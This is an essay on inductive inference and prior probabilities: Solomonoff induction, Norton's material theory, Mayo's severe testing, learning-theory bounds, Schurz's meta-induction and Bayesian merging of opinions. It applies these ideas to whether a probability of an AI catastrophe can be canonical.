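How long a program is depends on the programming language. Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually answer with the invariance theorem, which *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states briefly. Let U and V be two universal machines, meaning computers that can run any program, and let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x on U. Then for every x,

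|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where c depends only on the two machines. The reason is that V can run any program written for U if an interpreter comes first, so the program gets longer by the length of the interpreter at most.

The constant c is harmless if there is a great deal of data. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine. But c is in the exponent of the weights, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates that a hypothesis's prior weights on two machines can differ by a factor of up to 4^c. The odds between two hypotheses can change by the same factor, because one program may become c bits shorter while the other becomes c bits longer.

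If c is 100 bits, about as much as thirteen typed characters, then 4^c is more than 10⁶⁰. Offsetting a difference that large would take 127 independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, which is far more evidence than forecasters of catastrophes have. This is only an upper limit, and the results from two reasonable languages might differ much less on a particular question, but the theorem doesn't require the languages to be reasonable.

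Any prior can be presented as a preference for simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that a person only has to give the shortest codes to the hypotheses she already considers most probable. Ben, who gives catastrophe a probability of 20%, could use a language in which that hypothesis takes 3 bits to write down, while Ada, who gives it 1%, could use one in which it takes 7. Ebtekar and colleagues also cite Leike and Hutter's result that universal priors can assign any probability distribution to sequences of a fixed finite length.

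Averaging over all the languages doesn't make the prior neutral, because someone has to choose the weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that mixing over all universal machines yields the same class of priors as picking one machine.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) offers a respectable defence, which is that researchers in this field rely only on results that hold for every universal machine and treat numerical probabilities as fixed only up to a constant factor. This policy is sensible for theorems about infinite sequences, but it doesn't provide the number people wanted from a risk forecast, because "1%, up to a constant factor" could be Ada's estimate or Ben's.

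### Simplicity relative to what one already knows

Ebtekar and colleagues ask what is simple for someone who already has certain information, rather than trying to find the one correct language. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a person with a copy on her shelf can identify it in three words. They call everything a forecaster can already consult, including her data, books and software, her "information vantage point". A hypothesis counts as simple if she can write it as a short program with access to all of this. The choice of language then matters much less, because she can look up an interpreter instead of writing one out.

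Their main theorem shows that the resulting forecaster's total log loss exceeds any rival's by no more than the information about the observations that the rival's program contains and her vantage point lacks, plus a small constant. Another theorem shows that no short program can be expected to create such information, even by making random choices. For example, a rival program might give a probability of 100% to a catastrophe in 2043 and turn out to be right. It would beat her easily, but nobody with only her information could have known to trust it.

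This is a guarantee that no realistic alternative would do much better, but Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't ensure accurate predictions. The method is still incomputable, and the theorem holds only for log loss. If the forecaster has to answer yes or no, she will be wrong every time on some sequences, even though one of two simple strategies, always saying "yes" or always saying "no", would be right at least half the time. The method also still depends on a choice of reference computer, which Ebtekar and colleagues think matters little as long as everyone agrees on a suitable one.

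A result in their appendix shows a problem with estimating risk this way. Suppose the record is a long run of years without a disaster. A forecaster who treats that record as the start of the sequence she is predicting will give a disaster next year a probability that approaches zero as the record gets longer. A forecaster who treats the same record as background information and starts a new sequence will always give it at least some fixed positive probability. Both have the same facts, but the first wants a low total loss over past and future together, while the second wants to do well on the new sequence alone. They can't determine from the record which goal to choose.

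This proposal seems to be the best so far, partly because it involves no pretence of starting from nothing. The vantage point can include all of physics and history. Two people with different information will usually have different priors, and someone who doubts a forecast can ask what went into it.

### Is a low default neutral?

Many people have a simpler idea of neutrality, which is to give any dramatic claim about the future a very low probability and raise it only in response to good arguments.

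The philosopher David Thorstad defends a view of this sort in criticizing longtermism, the idea that improving the very long-term future should be a moral priority. He thinks the case for longtermism depends on claims that are implausible to begin with and for which nobody has offered enough evidence. One of these is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon become very low and remain so. In the versions Thorstad has in mind, the risk is perhaps 10–20% this century, falls by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stays low for something like a million or a billion years.

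Thorstad objects to giving a claim like the time of perils a probability of, say, 1% without new evidence, since anyone can invent dramatic hypotheses. For example, he would give a probability below 10^−100 to the hypothesis that everyone in the future will have to listen to Christmas carols forever. Rival accounts of the future can't all be true, so most must be very improbable. He therefore thinks such a claim needs extensive argument before it gets more than a trivial probability.

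The probability axioms justify some limits on a prior. Two hundred mutually exclusive futures can't each have a probability of 1%. Adding uncertain claims to a story also lowers its probability. If a story makes four claims, and each has a 10% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a 1 in 10,000 chance. But the axioms don't determine which of the two hundred futures are improbable, or whether 10% is the right chance for each claim.

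Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers whom Thorstad criticises, replies that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. He thinks Thorstad assumes that humanity could not possibly settle other star systems within the next two thousand years, and he finds this confidence extreme. According to Chappell, neither side can treat its own priors as justified by default and leave the other side to do all the arguing. (He also says that his own 1% was just an illustration in an argument about expected value.)

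Chappell is right that a low default isn't neutral. Someone who puts the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe before 2100 at one in a million is 99.9999% sure that it won't, which is extreme confidence about several decades of engineering and politics.

A catastrophe could also happen in many ways. Suppose there are a thousand mutually exclusive stories about how AI could cause one, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Each story deserves Thorstad's scepticism, but the probability that one of them happens is 10%.

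A sceptic could answer that even the general claim requires many things to go wrong. The LessWrong post about AI doomers makes this argument and lists several points at which the path to disaster might fail. One commenter suggested reversing the argument, since any plan for humanity's survival could also fail at many points. If a path has ten steps, and each step has an 80% chance of working out given the earlier ones, the whole path has a chance of about 11%. The estimated probability of disaster is therefore about 11% if the forecaster describes disaster as the ten-step path, and about 89% if the forecaster describes survival that way.

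Another commenter said that whoever chooses the baseline and assigns the burden of proof effectively controls the debate. The commenter still thought that the burden falls on people who predict an AI catastrophe, and that they have met it.

A low prior may still be reasonable, since no invention has yet killed a tenth of humanity and every past prediction of the end of the world has failed. But a sceptic who gives these reasons is relying on the historical record and assuming that AI is comparable to past cases, and other people can examine both.

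## Background facts and statistical tests in place of a prior

Some philosophers and statisticians think an inference does not need a neutral prior, because reasons that other people can examine are enough to support it. They disagree about what those reasons should be. Candidates include facts about the subject, the method of data collection, and the track records of rival methods.

### Norton's material theory

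Marie Curie prepared one sample of radium chloride and inferred that all radium chloride would form the same kind of crystals. One sample is usually a poor basis for such a generalization, but John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks a fact about crystals justified her inference. Nineteenth-century researchers had established that, roughly, each crystalline substance has its own characteristic form (Haüy's principle), so one sample was enough to identify the form of radium chloride.

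Norton (2025), in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, summarises his material theory of induction, which holds that particular facts about a subject license particular inductions and that no rule of induction works everywhere. Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, discusses another of Norton's examples. A scientist who finds that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C can reasonably conclude that all bismuth does, because samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. She can't generalise in the same way from a few samples of wax, because she knows no similar fact about wax. The two arguments have the same form, so their form can't explain why only one of them is good.

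Norton treats probabilities in the same way. A pollster can reason from a sample to a whole population because she chose the people at random, which is a fact about how she worked. Without some such fact, Norton warns, a calculated number may merely reflect the misuse of a method. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), he complains that Bayes' theorem has a "voracious appetite" for priors and likelihoods, which have to come from outside the calculation. The known facts might therefore not justify any probability of catastrophe, a possibility Ada and Ben never considered when they argued over 1% and 20%.

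### Small-e empiricism

Norton holds that the background facts come only from experience. He calls this view "small-e empiricism", to distinguish it from an older "Big-E" version on which we can learn from experience only about experience itself. Norton (2026), in *small-e empiricism*, argues that scientists were right to drop that restriction. Observations can strongly support claims about things far beyond anything we observe, though never infallibly.

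He defends the view in two steps in *Small-e empiricism Defined and Defended* (2025). He first argues that experience can provide this support because a continuous physical process connects us with what we study. When Edwin Hubble studied distant galaxies, their light travelled to a telescope, and an instrument split it into its component frequencies. Astronomers then reasoned back from lines on a photographic plate to the speed of the galaxy. If a result is wrong, they can retrace the steps and find the error. Hubble's distances, for example, were wrong because of mistaken assumptions about a type of variable star.

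Norton also argues that no other way of learning about the world has worked. People have tried mathematical beauty, innate ideas and revelation, but he finds that these succeed only in "explaining" what observers have already discovered. In 1596 Johannes Kepler used the five regular solids to explain why there were exactly six planets, but astronomers later found more. Appeals to simplicity, he thinks, succeed only when they indirectly rely on background facts. If he is right, a preference for short computer programs can't replace knowledge of the subject.

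This defence relies on induction, since it infers from past failures that other methods will keep failing. It may persuade someone who already trusts induction and wants to know which evidence to apply it to, but it won't persuade Hume's sceptic.

It also gives a forecaster less than it gives an astronomer, who can observe the light from a galaxy. Nobody can yet observe a catastrophe in 2080, so any evidence about it has to rely on a generalisation from the past or present. Norton accepts that support can be weak, and that in some fields we may never get enough experience, but he warns against giving up early. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte said that nobody could ever know the chemical composition of the Sun. Within a few decades the astronomer Norman Lockyer had found a line in the Sun's spectrum that turned out to come from a new element, helium.

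### What supports the background facts?

Haüy's principle is itself a generalisation that researchers learned by induction. According to Norton's theory, they needed earlier background facts to learn it, and still earlier facts to learn those.

Kelly argues that this regress defeats Norton's claim to have escaped Hume's problem of induction. According to the material theory, a person can learn something by induction only if she already knows a fact that licenses the inference. Before anyone had inductive knowledge, people knew only what they had observed, what followed logically from it, and whatever they could know without experience. The first licensing fact would have to be among these. But it would also have to support conclusions that go beyond our observations, and all of Norton's examples of such facts were themselves learned by induction. So it seems that people needed some inductive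 knowledge before they could get any.

Norton suggested that the chains of support might end in brute facts of experience. Kelly replies that Hume's sceptic already grants us all the observations we like and asks only how we can infer anything beyond them.

Norton later replied by comparing science to an arch, whose stones hold each other up. For instance, historians' methods of dating artefacts help to calibrate radiocarbon dating, which in turn supports the historians' dates. He argues that the objection depends on seeing science as a tower instead, in which each layer rests only on the layers below.

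Norton thinks an investigator may adopt a background claim as a hypothesis before she has evidence for it, but she must later find independent evidence or withdraw whatever she inferred from the claim. Ancient astronomers calculated the distances of the planets by assuming that the spheres carrying them were packed tightly together, and nobody ever found independent support for that assumption. Copernicus also calculated distances, by assuming that the planets circle the Sun, and his assumption later received extensive support, notably from Newton's mechanics.

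This answers Kelly's question about how inquiry gets started, since the first investigators could guess. It less clearly answers the sceptic, who can ask why claims that support each other should be true. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also doubt that Norton escapes the regress. Norton responds that circular support does harm only if it produces a contradiction or leaves several answers open, and that researchers normally fix both problems by revising their claims or collecting more evidence. He also thinks competition between two rival systems is unstable, because a small advantage in evidence gives one system more facts to reason from, which then increases its advantage.

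Norton concedes in a 2026 reply to commentators that no short proof shows a mature science is secure. He compares such a science to a huge building that people can check only by visiting each part. He is somewhat reassured that any scientist who found an unsupported part would become famous.

All of this relies on more evidence coming in. We can reasonably expect it for asteroid impacts, where orbital physics, craters and telescope surveys can each be checked against the others. That expectation is much less reasonable for a technology that is ten years old and changing quickly. A forecaster may adopt the hypothesis that most AI catastrophes would come suddenly, but by Norton's standard her forecast remains provisional until she finds independent support for that hypothesis, and a catastrophe could happen before she does.

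### Confidence intervals and significance tests

Classical statisticians also avoid putting a prior on hypotheses. Suppose an agency wants to know what share of a country's 10,000 dams has a certain fault. It inspects 400 dams chosen at random and finds the fault in 40. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 13%.

The 95% describes the procedure. If the agency drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share, whatever that share was. To conclude that there is a 95% probability that the true share lies between 7% and 13%, the agency would also need a prior over the possible shares.

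A significance test works in a similar way. Suppose an official claims that at least 15% of the dams are faulty. If the true share were exactly 15%, a random sample of 400 would contain 40 or fewer faulty dams only about 0.2% of the time, and a higher share would make such a sample even rarer. The agency can reject the claim without anyone first judging how plausible it is.

The agency does need a statistical model of the sampling, which the random choice of dams supplies. If the inspectors had visited only dams near main roads, the formula would still give 7% to 13%, but nobody would have a reason to expect the true share to fall in that range. Norton would say that the random choice was the background fact that licensed the inference.

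### Severe testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built a general account of evidence on this kind of statistics. In her view, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one it would very probably have failed if it were false.

If 15% of the dams were faulty, a sample would have contained more than 40 faulty dams about 99.8% of the time, so the claim that fewer than 15% are faulty has passed with a severity of 99.8%. On the same data, the claim that fewer than 11% are faulty has a severity of only about 70%. These numbers measure how well the inspection tested each claim, not the probability that the claim is true.

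The approach has three advantages over a search for the right prior. One is that it accounts for how an analyst arrived at a result. Suppose she tests 100 independent possible warning signs of disaster, each with a 5% chance of appearing significant by luck. She has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that looks significant, so finding one is almost no evidence that it works. Bayesians can account for the search too, but they must remember to include it in their description of the evidence.

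A tester also doesn't need to know how probable the evidence would be if every theory formulated so far were false, a number forecasters almost never have. She only needs to know how often her test would miss a particular kind of error. She can also test her assumptions one at a time, which replaces the regress of assumptions with a list of checks, some of them easy. For example, if the agency doubts that its sample was random, it can compare the ages of the inspected dams with those in the national register.

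But a claim can be severely tested only if a suitable test exists. Suppose a new technology has caused no catastrophe in its first ten years, and someone claims that it will cause none before 2100. Those ten years would probably have looked the same even if a catastrophe were going to arrive suddenly in 2080, so they hardly test the claim. The opposite claim hasn't passed a severe test either. Unlike the probabilities of the two claims, their severities need not add up to 100%, so Mayo can say that there is poor evidence for both. That is an honest report of the evidence, but it isn't enough for someone who has to decide how much to spend on prevention.

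### Learning from a fixed class of rules

Learning theory, the mathematical study of machine learning, gives guarantees that assume a restricted set of possible rules but need no prior weights on them. Suppose H is a finite class of rules, and one of them is perfect. A learner sees m examples, drawn independently from some source, and picks any rule in H that fits them all. She will tolerate an error rate of ε on future cases, and a probability of δ that her rule does worse.

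Call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad rule gets one random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the number of rules in the class. The probability that any bad rule fits all the examples is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm), and this is no greater than δ if

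m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The earlier puzzle with the numbers from 0 to 18 had 361 straight lines. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives (5.89 + 3.00)/0.1, so 89 examples are enough. The size of the class has little effect on this number, since 228 examples would be enough for a million times as many rules.

The guarantee depends on two substantive assumptions, that the class contains a perfect rule and that future cases come from the same source as the examples. The puzzle shows why the source matters. Suppose it produces only the inputs 4, 8 and 11. The straight line f₁(x) = x fits every example, and so does its rival f₂, which belongs to another family of 361 rules. The formula gives 89 examples for either family, and the guarantee is correct for both, because both functions will remain right about 4, 8 and 11. But they disagree about 0, and more examples from this source would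 not show which is right there.

If the source produced all 19 inputs equally often and f₁ were the true function, 89 examples would almost certainly rule out every function in f₂'s family. So evidence can show that a class is unsuitable, provided the examples cover the cases the learner cares about.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss a result that holds even if no rule in the class is perfect. The learner picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on n examples, and its expected error rate exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most √(ln|H|/2n). For 361 rules and 89 examples, this bound is 18 percentage points, and she needs 295 examples to reduce it to 10. She can also use data to choose between classes. If she uses half of 1,000 examples to pick a rule this way from each of 1,000 classes, and the other half to choose among those rules, her expected error rate will be at most about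 8 points above that of the best of these 1,000 procedures.

They use such results to defend what they call a model-relative justification. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, such as a class of rules or a Bayesian prior. We can ask whether such a method makes good use of the model it is given, but not whether it suits the world in general, because it contains no assumptions about the world until someone supplies a model. For example, picking the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the data leads towards the best rule in the class, while picking the one that makes the most leads towards the worst. Anyone with reason to trust the model therefore has reason to trust the first method and not the second.

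Sterkenburg and Grünwald base their reply to the no-free-lunch theorems on this, but they admit that it leaves open what justifies the model. Trying to answer that question soon leads back to ordinary induction and Hume's problem of justifying it. They also say the requirement of a single unchanging source can be relaxed only slightly.

Both assumptions are hard to meet when forecasting catastrophes, and a low error rate can be misleading. A rule that predicts "no catastrophe" every year misses every catastrophe, yet its error rate is below 10% if catastrophes happen in fewer than one year in ten. A forecaster choosing among 361 rules who wanted an error rate below one in 10,000 would need about 89,000 independent examples. At one example per year, that is longer than any civilisation has kept records.

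### Schurz's meta-induction

In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (2024), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz tries to do without any assumptions about the world. He thinks we can prove that a certain strategy is optimal, in the sense that no available alternative does better in the long run. He accepts that nobody can prove in advance that induction is reliable, since there are possible worlds where every method fails.

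The strategy applies induction to methods of prediction rather than to events. In each round, several methods predict the next event, and each receives a score between 0 and 1. The "meta-inductivist" predicts a weighted average of their predictions. Each method's weight is proportional to e^(ηS), where S is its total score so far and η shrinks slowly over the rounds. Methods with good records soon dominate the average. Copying the current leader would not work, because an opponent could make each leader fail as soon as it took the lead.

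Schurz draws on a branch of machine learning that Sterkenburg identifies as prediction with expert advice. The theorem is that the meta-inductivist's long-run average score is never below that of the best method she has access to. This holds for every possible sequence of events, even if some of the rivals are genuine clairvoyants or are trying to deceive her. After n rounds with m rival methods, her average score is below that of the best one by at most

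1.77 × √(ln m / n)

Schurz then adds the empirical premise that scientific induction has so far predicted better than clairvoyance or guesswork, and concludes that the meta-inductivist should now favour it. He thinks this avoids Hume's circle because the proof of optimality didn't assume that induction works. Sterkenburg objected that the argument supports trusting scientific induction only now and for the next prediction. Schurz has since extended the method to predictions about the more distant future, but he concedes that it can't justify laws meant to hold forever.

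The guarantee is of little use for forecasting a single unprecedented event. With ten rival methods, the bound is 0.027 after 10,000 rounds and 0.27 after 100. After one round it is 2.7, which is useless because two scores can differ by at most 1. A long record on other questions would not help much either. Over 1,000 forecasts, being completely wrong about an extinction would lower the average score by only 0.001, so a strategy can be optimal by this standard and still get the most important forecast wrong.

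Before the first round, all the scores are zero and all the weights are equal. If Ada and Ben are the only forecasters, the meta-inductivist will give catastrophe a probability of 10.5%. If a third person joins who agrees with Ben, that probability will rise to 13.7%, although nobody has learned anything about the technology. The equal weights again apply the principle of indifference, this time to forecasters instead of outcomes.

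Meta-induction is also optimal only relative to the methods the meta-inductivist can consult. If all of them are bad at predicting catastrophes, the meta-inductivist will do about as badly as the best of them.

### Which version of the question each view answers

Only Schurz addresses the strict version of the question, which allows no substantive assumptions. His theorem holds whatever the world is like, but it compares forecasters' long-run scores and doesn't determine what probability any of them should give a catastrophe. The answer to the strict version is therefore still no.

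Norton and Mayo are better read as answering the version of the question that allows assumptions with empirical support of their own. They explain that this support would be either independent evidence for the background facts or tests that would probably have exposed a false assumption. By either standard, some forecasts of asteroid impacts can qualify, but a precise probability of an AI catastrophe currently looks hard to defend.

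Learning theory fits the version of the question that allows assumptions both sides accept. If Ada and Ben agree on a class of rules and on where future cases will come from, they can calculate how much data they need, and neither can reasonably reject the result. But if Ben thinks the next decade will be unlike the last and Ada doesn't, they disagree about where future cases will come from, and they can't use the theory to determine who is right.

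## When evidence overrides the prior, and when it cannot

Ada and Ben could also leave their dispute about the next decade open until enough evidence accumulates to outweigh their different starting points. This often works in science. Whether it works for forecasts of catastrophe depends on how well each observation distinguishes between the rival views and how many observations arrive in time.

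### How fast priors wash out

Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a prior probability of 0.1% and another gives it 20%, close to the gap between the sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. Suppose also that the two forecasters agree on the likelihood ratio of every new observation. If the observations are independent under each hypothesis, they can multiply the ratios.

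| Observations | Likelihood ratio of each | Starting from 0.1% | Starting from 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 | 3.1% | 89% |
| 10 | 2 | 51% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 2 | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.16% | 29% |
| 100 | 1.05 | 12% | 97% |

Ten observations with a ratio of 2 have a combined ratio of 1,024, enough to move the sceptic from near-certainty of safety to about even odds. Ten with a ratio of 1.05 have a combined ratio of only 1.63.

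As with Ada and Ben earlier, the gap grows at first. Here it grows from 20 percentage points to 86 after five observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. A growing disagreement therefore doesn't show that the evidence is failing to override the priors.

The number of observations that a forecaster needs is

n = ln(target odds / prior odds) / ln(likelihood ratio)

The sceptic needs 17 observations with a likelihood ratio of 2 to get from 0.1% to 99%, or 236 with a ratio of 1.05. If the ratio is exactly 1, the observations don't change the probability, however many there are.

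Likelihood ratios can be close to 1 even when two theories differ substantially. Suppose one theory implies that a technology will have a serious accident in 20% of years, and its rival implies 10%. Each accident doubles the odds of the 20% theory, and each quiet year multiplies them by 8/9. If the 20% theory is true, its odds grow by about 4.5% a year over the long run. Someone who initially gave it a probability of 0.1% would need roughly 260 years of evidence to reach 99%.

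Forecasters can also easily overestimate how many independent observations they have. If the ten observations with a ratio of 2 are really two events, each reported by five newspapers, the combined ratio is 4, and the forecasters end up at 0.4% and 50%.

### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result about the merging of opinions. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for everything they might ever observe, and let ωₜ be the first t observations. The theorem is:

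If a probability distribution P gives positive probability to every event that another distribution Q does, then their predictions converge as observations accumulate. With Q-probability 1, the largest difference across all events between the probabilities P and Q assign, given the first t observations, approaches 0 as t → ∞.

The expression between the bars is the gap between the two people's forecasts for an event E after both have seen the same t observations. The theorem covers the largest such gap, so it applies to forecasts about the distant future as well as about tomorrow.

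Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. If P represents Ada's beliefs and Q represents Ben's, this means Ada has not ruled out anything that Ben considers possible. Ben must then be certain that their forecasts will converge. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, if Ben also hasn't ruled out anything that Ada considers possible, both must be certain of this.

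Many Bayesians use this theorem to answer the complaint that priors are subjective. They argue that people can start with whatever priors they like because shared evidence will bring their beliefs together.

But a person can rule something out without noticing. Suppose Ada is certain that the chance of an accident is 10% every year, and Ben is certain that it is 20%. Both consider every finite record of accidents possible, but Ada gives probability zero to the claim that accidents will happen in 20% of years in the long run, while Ben is sure of it. Their forecasts for the next year will stay at 10% and 20% forever. If each had given the other's rate even a small probability, their forecasts would have converged.

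Absolute continuity depends on which events people give probability zero, not on how close their opinions are. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, point out that two people who give an event probabilities of 1% and 99% can satisfy the condition, while two who give it probabilities of zero and one in a million cannot. They also deny that rationality requires absolute continuity. When there are uncountably many possibilities, everyone has to give some of them probability zero, and nothing requires two people to choose the same ones. In their view, the condition assumes a great deal of initial agreement.

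Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) show in *Merging and Testing Opinions* that merging essentially requires absolute continuity, the condition that one person gives positive probability to every event the other does, so we can't simply drop it. The merging theorem also requires that the probabilities of a infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events sum to the probability that one of them occurs, which some accounts of rational belief don't demand. Without that rule, two people can agree on the probability of every finite record but disagree about infinite ones, and any data they collect will support both of them equally.

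Pomatto and colleagues link this to the problem of designing a test that catches experts who know nothing without failing those who honestly report what they know. If experts may announce any opinion that satisfies the weaker rules, an ignorant expert can find a strategy that will probably pass the test, whatever happens. If they may announce only opinions that merge with every compatible opinion, the tester can design a test that an ignorant expert cannot be sure of passing, whatever strategy they use.

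### Why the theorem sets no deadline

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about the limit as t goes to infinity, so it doesn't give a date by which two people's probabilities will be within, say, five percentage points of each other. For any deadline, someone could start with a prior so low that the gap would still be larger than that when the deadline arrived.

Convergence can also come too late to be useful. In Nielsen and Stewart's version of the theorem, the observations eventually settle every question of interest. The theorem therefore allows Ada and Ben to disagree until the last day of 2099 about whether a catastrophe will happen before 2100, and to agree only once they can see whether one did.

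Short-range forecasts have better guarantees than long-range ones. *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2026) distinguishes strong merging, which covers the infinite future, from weak merging, which covers only the next observation. Vovk (2024) writes in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* that there are numerical bounds for one-step-ahead forecasts, but that all the results he knows about long-range forecasts are "merely asymptotic".

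Vovk's theorem doesn't assume absolute continuity. He imagines a sceptic who bets play money against two forecasters, at the odds each offers, and may never go into debt. The sceptic has a strategy which guarantees that either the forecasts converge or his winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit, which discredits that forecaster.

We can use the bets in Vovk's proof to see how long this might take. Let p and q be the two forecasters' probabilities for the next event. If the sceptic places his bets one round at a time, each round multiplies the product of his two stakes by 1/H², where

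H = √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))

Suppose one weather forecaster always gives a 20% chance of rain and another always gives 40%. The product of the sceptic's returns against the two grows a hundredfold in 94 days, so by then he has multiplied his money at least tenfold against one of them. Now suppose they forecast the chance of a catastrophe in the next year, and one always says 0.01% and the other 0.2%. Over a century these amount to 1% and 18%, which is a large disagreement, but the sceptic would need about 3,800 years to be sure of the same tenfold gain.

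### Certain of success

The theorem also concerns what Ben expects, which may not be what happens. It allows exceptions that Ben gives probability zero, and if the actual world is one of them, he and Ada may never agree. A similar theorem implies that Bayesians must be certain their own probabilities will converge to the truth, provided the evidence eventually settles the question.

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, thinks this certainty is a fault ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). In one example, a Bayesian sees the digits of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and has to judge whether it encodes a rational number, which it does if the digits eventually repeat in a fixed pattern. Suppose she is open-minded, meaning that whatever digits she has seen, some continuation would convince her that the number is rational and another would convince her that it isn't. An opponent could show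 her a repeating pattern until she thinks the number is probably rational, then break the pattern until she thinks it is probably irrational, and keep alternating forever. She would never settle on an answer, yet she assigns probability zero to that outcome.

Belot argues that such failures are typical by a topological standard, which can be explained with a game. Two players build an endless sequence by taking turns to add as many digits as they like. A set of sequences is negligible if the second player can always ensure that the finished sequence falls outside it. The set of sequences on which the open-minded Bayesian succeeds is negligible in this sense.

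Kadane, Schervish and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reply that Belot's standard of modesty is self-defeating, because anyone who adopted it would need extreme prior opinions about long-run frequencies. For example, in a topologically typical sequence of coin tosses, the share of heads never converges, and few people would want to be certain that a real coin would behave this way. They think modesty means letting new facts resolve disputes. Other philosophers have proposed priors that avoid the immodesty Belot describes, but Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, show that some of these priors can lead a person to become certain of something false.

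Belot's criticism undermines one way of reassuring people, though it doesn't show that evidence is useless. Ben's certainty that he and Ada will eventually agree follows from his prior, so it is not independent evidence that they will.

Another of Belot's examples is closer to the problem of forecasting catastrophes. Someone tosses a coin that has a bias of two-thirds towards either heads or tails, and the coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. A long series of tosses will reveal the bias. But any given series is equally probable for all three kinds of coin, so the likelihood ratio between "nickel" and "dime" is 1, and even a million tosses will not change anyone's beliefs about the kind of coin. Here Bayesians can admit that they might never find out which kind it is from the tosses, although they could find out by weighing it.

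### Evidence that drives people apart

The same evidence can also push people in opposite directions, as when the accidents raised Ben's probability of catastrophe and lowered Ada's. Nielsen and Stewart prove that this happens exactly when the person with the lower probability has a likelihood ratio below 1 and the person with the higher probability has one above 1. Their result covers any finite body of evidence, because a list of observations is equivalent to a single observation.

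In one example, two polling experts consider an election with four candidates, two from each party. One expert gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning and the other gives it 7/12. Then they learn who won the primaries, and their estimates move further apart, though neither has made a mistake. The first expert thinks the first party picked its weaker candidate and the second party its stronger one, and so lowers the first party's chance to 1/3. The other expert thinks the first party picked the best candidate of all four, and raises its chance to 2/3.

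People can even go from complete agreement to near-total disagreement, as in this version of another of their examples. Ada gives a 10% chance that a sealed box contains gold, and Ben gives it 90%. Before someone tosses a fair coin, they bet on a "match", which means either gold and heads or no gold and tails. Both give a match a probability of 50%. The coin lands heads. A match now requires gold, so Ada's probability drops to 10% and Ben's rises to 90%.

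Nielsen and Stewart's examples matter outside philosophy because people often treat polarisation as a sign of irrationality. In a 1979 experiment, subjects who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters crime read the same mixed set of studies, and each side became more confident in its view. Two psychologists later wrote that no imaginable standard for using evidence could justify this behaviour. The examples refute that general claim, although the subjects may still have reasoned badly.

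Polarisation need not last. Ada and Ben disagree about the match only because they disagree about the gold, and they can settle that by opening the box. But if absolute continuity fails, a Bayesian may have to expect permanent disagreement. Nielsen and Stewart replace absolute continuity with a weaker condition and prove what they call the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law. Under this law, a person who satisfies the weaker condition must be certain that she and the other person will either converge or polarise, but she needn't be certain which.

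### A case against convergence on AI

The 2026 LessWrong essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* combines several of these difficulties into an argument about AI. Its author calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks would yield roughly the same value from the available evidence, and thinks the probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical but that of an AI catastrophe is not. Unlike many critics of such forecasts, the author accepts Bayes' theorem and allows reasoners unlimited computing power.

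The essay's main example is a dispute between Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom, a philosopher, compared building superhuman AI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Yudkowsky, who has long warned that such an AI would probably kill everyone, replied with a parable in which the AI is an approaching asteroid. The author treats each outlook as a programming language, so a prior that favours short descriptions makes different futures probable under each.

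The author argues that averaging over many models does not necessarily avoid this, because a change of language can favour or penalise a whole cluster of models at once. Suppose the high-risk models together give catastrophe a probability of 90%, and the low-risk models give it 1%. If one language makes the high-risk cluster ten bits shorter than the low-risk cluster, the high-risk cluster gets 1,024 times the weight, and the average is 89.9%. If another language favours the low-risk cluster by ten bits, the average is 1.1%, so almost the whole disagreement remains.

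Ten observations with a likelihood ratio of 2 would cancel a ten-bit advantage. The argument therefore depends on what the author calls evidential screening, meaning that both clusters predict the history of AI so far equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them stays close to 1. Another year without disaster fits both a model in which disaster comes later and one in which it never comes. AI would then be like Belot's coin, where many tosses give no information about whether it is a nickel or a dime.

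### Do the rival views predict the same history?

If evidential screening holds, the conclusion follows. But the essay's appendix merely defines screening, and the theorem about averages applies only to cases that meet the definition. Elsewhere the author writes as if the definition proved that no data could help. The definition doesn't establish whether two particular views predict the same observations, so someone has to examine the views to find out.

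The author is right that some pairs of forecasts fit the same evidence equally well. For example, a quiet decade doesn't help anyone choose between a sudden catastrophe in 2080 and no catastrophe at all.

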